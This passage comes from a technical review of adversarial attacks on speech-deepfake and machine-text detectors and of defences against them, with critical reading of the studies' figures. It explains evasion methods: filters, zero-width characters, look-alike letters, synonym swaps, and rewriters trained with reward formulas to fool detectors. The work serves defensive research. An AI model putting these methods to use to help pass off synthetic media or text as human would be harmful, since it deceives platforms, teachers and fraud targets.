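| RawNet2 | Black-box | 95.8% → 91.9% | 87.7% → 64.0% | 94.6% → 78.8% |
| ResNet | Black-box | 99.1% → 85.9% | 98.2% → 62.9% | 99.7% → 63.5% |
| MS-ResNet | Black-box | 94.7% → 84.5% | 94.8% → 90.5% | 99.1% → 89.2% |

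Keeping a detector secret seems to protect it less than the drop from 94% to 84% suggests. The average black-box drop was 9 percentage points on ASVspoof 2019 but about 21 on each of the other two collections, and ResNet lost more than 35 points on each of those two. On WaveFake, the attack did three times as much damage to ResNet, which the attacker supposedly knew nothing about, as to Inc-TSSDNet, one of the surrogates.

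A small drop therefore mostly shows that this attack, built on these surrogates, transferred poorly to that target. The two surrogates come from the same family of networks, so they may be too similar to represent other designs. It is also unclear whether the headline figure, which is for MS-ResNet, is a black-box result, because the paper names MS-ResNet as a surrogate in one passage but treats it as unknown to the attacker in the results.

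Stronger transfer attacks fool detectors much more often. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) attacked detectors of synthetic singing, using three detector designs and eight pretrained backbones. Its method, MARS, succeeded in 89.36% of black-box attacks on average, compared with 76.28% for the best earlier method. An older attack that adds momentum to FGSM steps succeeded only 12.71% of the time against one combination. The paper attributes this to the older attack fitting the surrogate's decision boundary too closely. A developer who tested only with that attack could easily have concluded that the detector was safe.

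Attackers can also build the evasion into the speech generator. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) trained a vocoder, the part of a generator that produces the waveform, to fool detectors. Training against two detectors together made the speech better at fooling one not used in training. The paper attributes this to the vocoder learning to suppress traces that several detectors rely on. The speech also sounded better.

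### Simple edits and gradient attacks

Some attacks need no surrogate. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared simple edits with gradient-based attacks on five speech datasets and twelve detectors, six of which analysed waveforms and six spectrograms. The table shows average AUCs.

| Change to the recording | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
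|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Smoothing filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Fewer loudness levels | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool search for the smallest change that fools a detector, so the altered fakes often score just past its threshold. This probably explains why the two attacks lowered the waveform detectors' AUC less than PGD did.

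On average, simple edits left both groups of detectors performing close to chance. Some of these edits were drastic, though, including pitch shifts of an octave, which would make a cloned voice useless for impersonation. The detectors were also weak to begin with. Before any attack, the waveform detectors had an average AUC of 0.98 on ASVspoof 2019 but only 0.58 on the newest collection.

The figures for spectrogram detectors are unreliable. On the newest collection, each of these detectors has exactly the same AUC and EER under all four gradient-based attacks. Some other pairs of AUC and EER values are impossible. For example, one detector has an AUC of 0.54 and an EER of 0.23 after pitch shifting. An EER of 0.23 means the detector can catch 77% of fakes while flagging 23% of authentic speech, so its AUC must be at least 0.77 × 0.77, or 0.59.

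Uddin and colleagues then retrained four of the better detectors on altered recordings. After retraining, the two waveform detectors had an average AUC of 0.76 and the two spectrogram detectors 0.83, apparently on attacked speech. Before retraining, they had averaged about 0.80 and 0.88 on clean speech. Adversarial training seems to have recovered most of the lost performance, but its effect on clean-speech performance is unknown because the study gives no separate results for clean speech after retraining.

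### Training against the worst filter

*Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters* (Alavi, 2026) measured the cost of a defence more carefully, using a detector that combines AASIST with XLS-R, a large pretrained speech model. A white-box Malafide filter raised the detector's EER from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019, and from 11.0% to 37.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real-world recordings.

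Developers often train speech detectors with random filters so that they can cope with different microphones and phone lines. This gives limited protection because an attacker looks for the worst filter and a random one is rarely close to it. Alavi's method therefore keeps a bank of eight filters and makes them more harmful as training goes on. For each batch of recordings, the training program does the following:

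1. It passes each recording through a filter drawn at random from the bank.
2. It computes the detector's loss on the original and filtered versions.
3. It adjusts the detector to lower the loss.
4. It adjusts the filters to raise the loss, and scales back any filter that exceeds a limit on its total energy.

The last two steps use the same gradient computation, so the method takes only slightly longer than training with random filters. A pass through the data took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 for random filters and 4.4 for standard training.

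Four of the filters learn to make fakes seem authentic, and the other four learn to make authentic speech seem fake. The program applies all eight to both kinds of speech, so the detector can't use the presence of a particular filter as a clue. The detector minimises

the average over (x, y) of [L(f(x), y) + L(f(h∗x), y) + 1 − cos(e(x), e(h∗x))],

where h∗x is the recording after filtering and e is the detector's internal description of a recording. The cosine term penalises the detector if filtering changes that description.

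Alavi preregistered two studies, fixing the hypotheses, data and tests in time-stamped files before any test results existed. In the first, Alavi predicted that worst-case filters would beat random ones, but the results did not support this. The two methods had almost the same EER under attack, 6.9% and 6.7%, and worst-case filters did slightly worse on average across all tests.

In the first study's preregistered comparison with the standard detector, worst-case filters cut the attacked EER from 14.0% to 6.9%, with an improvement in all five training runs. Clean EER rose by 1.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the test set. The table shows these results and later comparisons that were not preregistered. The codecs are compression methods that were not used to train the detectors.

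| Training | Attacked, ASVspoof 2019 | Attacked, In-the-Wild | Clean, ASVspoof 2019 | Clean, phone lines | Clean, new codecs | Clean, In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 37.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| Worst-case filters, high energy limit | 6.9% | not tested | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Worst-case filters, lower limits | 5.1% | 27.8% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 13.1% |
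| Random filters | 8.7% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Additive noise | 6.4% | 44.9% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 11.5% |

On ASVspoof 2019, the preregistered defence lowered the EER under attack by 7.1 points and raised the EER on clean audio by 2.1 points. If EER is treated as a plain error rate, the defence reduces total errors only when attackers have filtered more than about 23% of the fakes. Below that share, a bank might still accept extra false alarms to stop a few expensive frauds.

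The lower energy limits look better on ASVspoof 2019, but Alavi chose them after seeing results on that dataset. In five new training runs, the EER under attack was 7.4% instead of 5.1%.

The second preregistered study tested the lower limits with a new attack on In-the-Wild recordings and ten training runs. The attacked EER was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random ones. Worst-case filters gave the lower EER in nine of the ten runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4.8 to 10.6 points. However, in the five new runs, clean EER on In-the-Wild was 2.1 points higher with worst-case filters than with random ones. The evidence for an improvement over the standard detector on In-the-Wild is weaker, because only five runs allowed that comparison and the standard detector did better in one of them.

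Even 28.7% is a very high error rate, and the attack was not at full strength. Tripling the attack's length in two runs raised the EER from 32.3% to 36.1% with worst-case filters and from 38.8% to 41.8% with random ones.

Training against additive noise, the usual defence for speech detectors, protected against filters on ASVspoof 2019. But on In-the-Wild recordings it left the detector more vulnerable than standard training did, with an EER of 44.9% compared with 37.2%. Alavi tried only one simple version, with single-step noise and no tuning, so a better version might not have this problem. Still, the result is consistent with Athalye and colleagues' warning about training against a single kind of change.

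### Choosing when to stop training

Part of the standard detector's weakness may come from how developers choose its final version. During training, they save a checkpoint after each pass through the data and keep the one with the lowest error on validation recordings, whose fakes usually come from the same speech generators as those in the training data. In a follow-up study, Alavi instead chose checkpoints partly by their performance on generators absent from training, with and without a short filter attack. The table shows EERs on fakes from a further group of generators.

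| Training | Usual choice, attacked | Usual choice, clean | New choice, attacked | New choice, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.4% | 10.5% | 18.3% | 5.1% |
| Random filters | 33.7% | 13.3% | 25.2% | 9.3% |
| Worst-case filters | 31.7% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Additive noise | 33.7% | 14.8% | 22.5% | 7.4% |

With the checkpoint picked by the new rule, the standard detector was about as robust as the detector trained on worst-case filters and had half its clean error. Across all 48 training runs in the study, the new rule picked earlier checkpoints, after an average of 1.6 passes instead of 7.1. This is probably because longer training makes a detector depend on traces of particular generators, which new generators may not leave and a filter can remove.

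If this result holds up, developers could gain much of the robustness without losing clean accuracy. But Alavi ran each method only three times and used the same speech collection to choose the checkpoints and to report the results. The standard detector's checkpoint also came from a longer training run than the others. Alavi has not yet tried the new rule on the main test sets.

All the attacked EERs above come from white-box filters. Filters transferred from the standard detector did less damage, producing an EER of 4.3% against the preregistered defence, compared with 6.9% for white-box filters. But attackers could also train a surrogate with worst-case filters, which would probably make their attacks transfer better. Alavi also doesn't report how well a filter built on one standard detector works on another, so we can't tell how much the training helps against transferred filters.

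### Purifying only suspicious recordings

Kayhan and Yan avoid retraining. They purify each recording lightly, then apply strong purification only if its score has shifted by more than a set cutoff. Their purifier runs an image diffusion model on the spectrogram. For each detector, they chose the cutoff and both purification strengths to minimise the sum of clean and attacked EER on development data. They used the same settings against all three attacks, since an operator wouldn't know which attack to expect.

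On AASIST's development data, strong purification of every recording gave a clean EER of 6.3% and an average EER under attack of 19.7%. Purifying only suspicious recordings lowered these to 2.3% and 8.3%.

The table compares the method with nine others on test data. Each cell in the first three columns of results gives the clean EER, then the average EER under three white-box attacks that do not take the defence into account (two versions of PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack). The last two columns give the EER under an adaptive attack.

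| Defence | AASIST | RawGAT-ST | Res-TSSDNet | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% / 52.6% | 1.3% / 22.7% | 2.2% / 48.7% | 64.2% | 23.3% |
| Fewer loudness levels | 4.1% / 5.5% | 2.2% / 14.6% | 8.3% / 28.1% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Lower sampling rate and back | 2.7% / 16.0% | 2.7% / 26.8% | 3.0% / 31.5% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Low-pass filter | 2.1% / 19.9% | 1.8% / 21.2% | 4.5% / 32.5% | 30.0% | 19.2% |
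| Band-pass filter | 2.6% / 12.6% | 1.8% / 15.2% | 3.1% / 30.2% | 23.3% | 14.2% |
| Linear predictive coding | 2.8% / 37.5% | 1.8% / 20.9% | 4.5% / 46.0% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
| Random noise | 9.8% / 26.9% | 1.7% / 22.6% | 24.4% / 30.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Randomized smoothing | 14.4% / 20.9% | 1.8% / 22.3% | 21.6% / 27.4% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| DiffPure | 4.1% / 8.4% | 3.2% / 8.1% | 4.5% / 25.2% | 26.7% | 14.2% |
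| WavePurifier | 3.8% / 9.3% | 3.5% / 8.2% | 4.3% / 23.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Kayhan and Yan | 1.8% / 3.8% | 1.7% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 18.8% | 25.0% | 13.3% |

Against attacks that do not account for the defence, Kayhan and Yan's method has the lowest average EER on all three detectors, and it raises clean EER by less than one percentage point. Random noise and randomized smoothing raise clean EER far more on two of the detectors. On Res-TSSDNet, they raise it from 2.2% to more than 20%.

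Kayhan and Yan's method loses most of its advantage under the adaptive attack. On AASIST, rounding the waveform to fewer loudness levels gives a lower EER under attack, 16.7% compared with 25.0% for their method. On RawGAT-ST, their method beats a band-pass filter by 0.8 points. The adaptive test used only 120 fakes and 120 authentic recordings, so that lead amounts to about one recording.

The attacks in these tests all add noise to the waveform. Malafide changes the balance of frequencies instead, and a FoeGlass recording has no added pattern for a purifier to remove, so light purification may not reveal either. Transferred attacks could also be harder to spot if the attacker designed them to survive processing.

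Strong purification also adds 24 to 45 seconds per recording, depending on the detector. The system sent 5% of clean recordings to strong purification with AASIST, 2% with RawGAT-ST and 24% with Res-TSSDNet. On a live phone call, even light purification could delay the detector's answer until it is no longer useful.

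## Text detectors: attacks, defences and their cost

To hide a machine-written essay from a detector, attackers usually swap words, insert characters that readers don't notice, or have a language model rewrite the whole text, because they can't add faint noise as they would to an image or a recording. Each method defeats some detectors and hardly affects others.

### How text detectors work

Some text detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Generators tend to pick likely tokens, so machine-written text is usually more predictable than human writing. The simplest score is the average log-probability,

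score = (log p₂ + log p₃ + … + log p_N)/(N − 1),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. A high score suggests machine-written text.

*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) lists several variants. The log-rank score uses each token's rank among the model's predicted next tokens instead of its probability. DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how far the text's probability falls, on the theory that a generator's own wording is usually more probable than slight rewordings of it. Fast-DetectGPT, a later version, needs much less computation, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models. None of these methods needs training on examples of machine-written text.

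The other main kind of detector is a trained classifier. Developers take a pretrained language model, often RoBERTa, and fine-tune it on texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. The classifier learns cues in word choice and style, which may be specific to the generators whose text it was trained on.

### Why a small gradient step doesn't work

An attacker with a network's weights can compute how to change a token's embedding (the numbers that represent it) to lower the network's score. The altered embedding rarely matches a real token, so the attacker has to use a nearby one, which may affect the score quite differently or spoil the sentence. Each step in a text attack replaces a whole word, so the attacker can't make hundreds of tiny changes as in an image attack.

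The gradient can still show which words matter most. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate to rank the words and suggest replacements. The attack replaces words one at a time, queries the target for a label after each change, and then restores any word that didn't need replacing. Against a fine-tuned classifier, it succeeded on 96.6% of the texts the classifier had caught, with an average of 63 queries and changes to about 7% of the tokens.

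The transfer attack, which queried only the surrogate, had a success rate of 69.1%. Transfer was easier because the surrogate and the target belonged to the same family of networks and were trained on the same collection of texts. When the attack also queried the target, changing the surrogate or its training data changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. The choice of surrogate may still matter for a transfer attack, which can't use the target's answers to correct a poor surrogate's mistakes.

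### Characters, synonyms and paraphrases

Other attacks need no surrogate. One inserts zero-width characters, which are invisible on the screen, but the detector processes them as extra tokens. Another replaces letters with look-alikes. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different code, so swapping one for the other breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

Replacing words with synonyms works against detectors that score predictability because generators tend to choose likely words, and a synonym is usually less likely. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.92. If a synonym with a probability of 0.01 replaces the second token, the average falls to −1.84, even if the later probabilities stay the same. In a long text, the attacker has to replace many words to lower the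 average by that much.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on two English text collections, RAID and DetectRL. (This RAID is unrelated to the adversarial image set of the same name.) They took 1,440 human texts and 720 machine-written ones from each collection, and set each detector's threshold for 1% false positives on unaltered human texts.

The table shows the share of machine-written RAID texts that six of the detectors caught. Lastde treats the token probabilities as a time series, and RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphraser.

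| Detector | Unaltered | Zero-width characters | Look-alike letters | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 16% | 30% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 6% | 8% | 22% | 59% |
| Lastde | 41% | 22% | 69% | 9% | 18% |
| Average log-probability | 21% | 95% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 21% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 19% |

The synonym attack replaced about a fifth of the words and preserved meaning better than paraphrasing, with an average similarity to the original of 0.92 compared with 0.87. It cut Binoculars' detection rate by more than half. It lowered the AUC of the two trained classifiers by less than 0.03, but at this threshold one of them, RADAR, lost a third of its detections.

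Paraphrasing texts once with DIPPER, a model researchers have used as a standard test since 2023, weakened most detectors less than earlier research would suggest. All nine detectors caught fewer texts afterwards, though Binoculars lost only six percentage points. On DetectRL, Binoculars caught 78% of DIPPER paraphrases, compared with 73% of unaltered texts. Shill and Nandi think DIPPER leaves a signature of its own.

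That result doesn't hold for all rewriting. Translating the DetectRL texts into another language and back cut Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 9% and Fast-DetectGPT's from 65% to 7%. RADAR's rate hardly changed, going from 41% to 43%.

For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of text generator mattered more than any attack. Binoculars had an AUC of 1 on text from ChatGPT and 0.43 on text generated with some randomness by MPT, an older model. No attack lowered Binoculars' overall AUC by more than 0.18.

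### When human texts change too

Most tests alter only the machine-written texts. But people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and translators, and may copy invisible characters from a web page. Shill and Nandi therefore calculated two AUCs for each attack:

- one-sided AUC: altered machine text compared with unaltered human text
- two-sided AUC: altered machine text compared with human text altered in the same way.

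The two collections included 162 pairs of a detector and an attack. The attack raised the one-sided AUC in 39 pairs, significantly in 31. None of these showed a significant gain in the two-sided test, and 93 pairs showed a significant loss. The table gives some of the largest differences.

| Detector, attack and collection | AUC, unaltered | AUC, one-sided | AUC, two-sided | Altered human texts flagged |
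|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, zero-width characters, RAID | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Average log-probability, zero-width characters, DetectRL | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Binoculars, zero-width characters, RAID | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, paraphrase, RAID | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 20% |
| RADAR, translation and back, DetectRL | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 37% |

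In the first two rows, the detector's output depends on the invisible characters and hardly on who wrote the text. This would improve detection if only forgers used such characters. The one-sided figure is misleading because it doesn't account for innocent writers' text that may have gone through the same change.

RAID's zero-width attack inserts so many characters that almost no sequence of three characters survives intact, so a few stray zero-width characters copied from a web page would probably do much less harm. Translation is more worrying, because someone might well write in their first language and translate the result. The detectors also flagged between 5% and 14% of human texts that DetectRL had polished.

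A detector that performs better on unaltered text can still be more vulnerable to inserted characters. Switching Fast-DetectGPT to the larger pair of language models that its developers recommend raised its AUC on unaltered RAID texts from 0.83 to 0.85, but it also raised the share of human texts with zero-width characters that were flagged from 2% to 99.9%.

### Rewriters trained against detectors

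DIPPER gets no feedback from a detector when it rewrites a text. Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, instead trained a small language model to rewrite texts so that detectors miss them. For each text, the model writes several versions and receives a reward for each one,

reward = (1 − p) + 0.1 · s,

where p is the average probability of machine authorship according to two detectors, and s measures similarity in meaning to the original. Training adjusts the model to favour versions with above-average rewards. (The evasion term is also rescaled during training.)

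They then rewrote 14,656 machine-written texts once each, without querying any detector, and tested the results on the two training detectors and two others. One of the others, MAGE, is a trained classifier released with a benchmark of the same name. The first three columns of figures show detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Unaltered | Ordinary paraphrase by a language model | StealthRL | AUC after StealthRL |
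|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (used in training) | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (used in training) | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.09 |
| Binoculars (held out) | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.06 |
| MAGE (held out) | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 0.89 |
| Average | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% | 0.43 |

The attack transferred very well, but three of the four detectors were already weak. The reported success rate of 97.6% includes the 55% of texts that the detectors missed before any rewriting. Among the texts they had caught, the rate was still at least 94%. Binoculars also ran on small GPT-2 models here, whereas Shill and Nandi used a much larger pair.

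AUCs near zero mean that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT ranked nearly all the rewritten texts as more human than human writing. An operator who knew about the attack could therefore flag texts with unusually low scores. This would probably work only until attackers trained their rewriters to produce text with typical human scores, and it might also flag people who write in an unusual style.

The rewrites also preserved meaning less well than ordinary paraphrases. An automatic check of whether original and rewrite imply each other gave an average of 0.32, compared with 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases. A language model rated their similarity in meaning at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 4.1. An attacker who needs to keep the original meaning might have to discard many of the rewrites.

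Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to prevent this loss of meaning. Their method, DEPO, maximises evasion subject to a minimum average similarity of 0.85 on BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts in context. Training weights similarity by a multiplier λ, which changes after each step:

new λ = max(0, λ − η · (average similarity − 0.85)),

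where η sets how fast it adjusts. If the rewrites drift too far from the originals, λ rises and meaning counts for more. When they are close enough, λ falls and the model can concentrate on evasion.

The researchers trained DEPO against MAGE alone. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that each detector missed at its usual threshold, not at a threshold set to give 1% false positives.

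| Detector | Unaltered | Ordinary paraphrase | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (used in training) | 1% | 3% | 73% |
| RoBERTa | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

DEPO's average similarity was 0.857, about the same as the ordinary paraphrases' 0.854. Training DEPO against MAGE had a very large effect on MAGE and a modest effect on the detectors not used in training. Ordinary paraphrasing alone accounted for more than half of the increase against Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

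Raising the minimum similarity in meaning from 0.85 to 0.90 nearly eliminated the effect. The average probability MAGE assigned to the rewrites being machine-written rose from 29% to 98%. This is only limited reassurance, because ordinary paraphrases don't reach 0.90 either, and the stricter limit may leave too little room for any thorough rewriting.

RADAR withstood these transferred attacks best. When Wang and colleagues tested StealthRL, RADAR missed 28% of the original texts but only 1% of the rewrites, so the attack made the texts easier to detect. But when they trained a separate version of DEPO against RADAR, using texts from RAID, the share that RADAR missed rose from 44% to 95%. That version was much weaker against MAGE, which missed only 19% of its rewrites.

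A specialised detector may also be harder to fool. Wang and colleagues trained one on reviews of conference papers, and it caught at least 99.8% of unaltered machine-written reviews from later years, with a false positive rate of about 1%. Its AUC fell less under DEPO than the AUCs of general-purpose detectors.

Repeated paraphrasing without detector feedback seems less effective against RADAR. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested eleven detectors on short texts. RADAR's AUC for telling human-written from machine-written sentences was about 0.80, whether or not a language model had paraphrased the machine text three times. On pairs of sentences, it was 0.91 in both cases. But at a 1% false positive rate, RADAR caught only about 6% of single machine-written sentences, with or without paraphrasing.

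RADAR did worse when both texts had gone through a paraphraser and it had to distinguish the one a person had originally written. Its AUC was 0.75 in pairs and about 0.63 for single sentences. A detector may therefore detect machine paraphrasing without being able to determine whether a person wrote the original.

### Cleaning the text before scoring

The simplest defence is to undo character changes before the detector reads the text. Shill and Nandi removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alike letters with ordinary ones and converted special forms of characters to standard ones. They compared a list of 47 look-alikes with Unicode's full list of 1,861. The table below shows each detector's detection rate on attacked RAID texts after cleaning, as a percentage of its rate on unaltered text. The last column counts the detectors that flagged more unaltered human texts after cleaning than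 before.

| Cleaning | Zero-width characters | Look-alike letters | Extra spaces | Detectors with more false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small table | 100% | 86–104% | 0–92% | 0 of 9 |
| Small table, extra spaces removed | 99–100% | 86–103% | 90–100% | 1 of 9 |
| Full Unicode list | 100–102% | 80–105% | 92–101% | 4 of 9 |

Removing zero-width characters is completely effective and has almost no downside. After removal, the share of human texts flagged by the average log-probability detector fell from 98% back to 1%.

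The longer list did more harm because it maps many different characters to the same letter and can turn a capital "I" into a lowercase "l". It changed 15% of unaltered RAID texts, compared with 3% for the small table. One of its four increases in false positives may come from changes to spacing, since the same detector had more false positives when the researchers combined the small table with removing extra spaces.

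The small table covers nearly all the characters that RAID's attack uses, but on DetectRL it reversed only 62% of the substituted characters, compared with 98% for the full list. An attacker who knows the table can choose look-alikes that aren't in it. The tests also used only English. Replacing every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would garble genuine Russian, so an operator who handles several languages would have to limit the replacements, for example to words that mix alphabets.

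Cleaning can't undo synonym swaps or paraphrases, because the altered text consists of ordinary words. Shill and Nandi tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, reasoning that an attacker can't control what the operator's paraphraser writes. They made five paraphrases of each of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written texts. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on texts that an attacker had already paraphrased.

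Before this step, the average score was 4.56 for machine texts and −0.24 for human ones. Afterwards, the averages were −0.50 and −1.68, so the paraphraser removed most of the difference the detector relied on. Shill and Nandi cite an earlier defence that worked better, which trains a model to reverse an attacker's paraphrasing.

### Adversarially trained text detectors

To train RADAR, Hu and colleagues set two language networks against each other. One paraphrases machine-written texts and earns a reward when the other, the detector, takes the result for human writing. The detector minimises

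L(human texts) + λ · [L(machine texts) + L(paraphrased machine texts)],

where L is the average loss and λ offsets the fact that there are twice as many machine texts as human ones. The table shows average AUCs for texts from eight language models, with a paraphraser that RADAR had not met in training.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.904 | 0.426 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 0.900 | 0.627 |
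| Entropy (the language model's average uncertainty) | 0.472 | 0.651 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 |

Hu and colleagues attribute RADAR's lower AUC on unaltered text to a trade-off with robustness, but their comparison with other detectors isn't controlled. OpenAI's classifier was trained on output from an older generator, GPT-2. The log-rank detector had access to the model that generated each text, which an operator often wouldn't have. A controlled test would compare RADAR with the same network trained on the same texts without the paraphraser.

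Some of the loss may also come from tuning. For one of the eight language models, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 improved AUC from 0.906 to 0.937 on unaltered text and from 0.892 to 0.920 on paraphrased text. AUC overstates how well RADAR would work in use. In Shill and Nandi's test on unaltered RAID texts, RADAR had the highest AUC of the nine detectors, 0.87, but caught only 24% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars, with an AUC of 0.85, caught 74%.

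Li and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by applying their method, GREATER, and several others to the same network, with training sets of the same size. GREATER trains the detector on fresh examples from the word-replacement attack described above, and the attack also improves during training. The table shows attack success rates.

| Training | Character edits | Paraphrasing | Average of all attacks |
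|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.7% | 70.6% | 45.2% |
| With character-edited texts | 4.6% | 54.7% | 37.5% |
| With paraphrased texts | 32.3% | 6.3% | 35.9% |
| With altered embeddings | 33.2% | 68.0% | 42.9% |
| RADAR's method | 18.8% | 2.1% | 18.6% |
| GREATER | 8.9% | 3.5% | 5.5% |

As with images, training on one kind of attack gave little protection against another. Altering embeddings barely helped here, though it has made some text classifiers more accurate on clean data. GREATER did well even against paraphrasing, which was not used in its training. Paraphrasing succeeded 3.5% of the time when the attack was updated during training, compared with 34% when the set of altered texts was fixed.

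GREATER's own attack still succeeded 46.1% of the time against the finished detector, down from 96.6%. The low average therefore understates how often the strongest attack in the study succeeds. Results also varied between networks trained with GREATER, with paraphrasing succeeding on 2% of texts against the largest network and 43% against one of the smallest.

These success rates don't measure how the defence affects accuracy on clean data, since a detector that flagged every text would reduce the attack success rate to zero. Li and colleagues' accuracy figures, apparently for unaltered text, are more informative. GREATER raised accuracy from 68.3% to 72.9% in German and from 56.0% to 66.2% in Urdu.

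That is an improvement in a controlled comparison, but the detectors were poor in both languages. If half of each test set was machine-written and F1 refers to machine text, the F1 scores that Li and colleagues report imply that the detector trained with GREATER wrongly flagged about half of the German human texts and two-thirds of the Urdu ones. Ordinary training gave slightly higher false-positive rates. Neither result is much use for estimating how much accuracy a detector that works well in English would lose with GREATER.

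### How good any detector can be

A better defence can't help if human and machine-written texts are too similar. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used the total variation distance (TV) to derive a limit that applies to every detector. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine-written text falls in the set and the probability that a human-written text does. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

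The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its detection rate can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

A detection rate also can't exceed 1. The area under the highest ROC curve that satisfies both limits gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At 1% false positives, the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of machine texts. An AUC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey, explains that when human and machine text are very similar, even the best detector may do only slightly better than guessing.

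Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that attackers can evade detection by using advanced language models to imitate human writing more closely. A watermark avoids this problem by deliberately making machine text different from human text, which can keep the total variation distance (TV) between them high.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this conclusion is too pessimistic, because the distance grows with the amount of text. For independent samples from one source, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) likewise objects that the original argument ignores text length and the possibility of collecting several texts.

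For example, suppose a habit of phrasing appears in 60% of machine-written sentences and 40% of human ones, and there is no other difference. TV for one sentence is 0.2, and a detector that judges by a single sentence is right 60% of the time. With a majority vote over 25 independent sentences, it is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 sentences, about 98%. If a better generator narrows the gap to 55% and 45%, the detector needs roughly 400 sentences to reach the same 98%.

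The two results are compatible, since the limit applies to whatever amount of text the detector examines. The reply helps a platform that can pool many posts from one account more than a teacher with a single essay. Sentences in an essay also aren't independent, so each adds less evidence than in the example. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) cites a calculation that about 500 words should be enough even when TV is very small, but this applies to the best possible detector and doesn't explain how to build one.

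Text length affects existing detectors differently. When Shill and Nandi cut RAID texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 72% to 32%, while Binoculars' stayed about the same. RADAR's rose from 24% to 74%, but only because it tended to flag anything short, including 61% of the human texts. Training data can cause the opposite bias. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* notes that ChatGPT tends to give longer answers than people do, so a detector trained without controlling for length may flag human texts for being long.

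## What lost accuracy means for authentic media

A small rise in a detector's false-positive rate can affect many people, because authentic uploads usually far outnumber fakes. Suppose users upload 990,000 authentic files and 10,000 fakes to a platform. A detector that misses 1% of fakes and flags 1% of authentic files will flag 9,900 of each, so half its flags are right. If a defence raises both error rates to 3%, the detector will flag 9,700 fakes and 29,700 authentic files, so about a quarter of its flags are right.

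Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give the general formula,

share of flags that are right = πD/(πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of uploads that are fake (the base rate), D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. When π is small, the result depends far more on F than on D.

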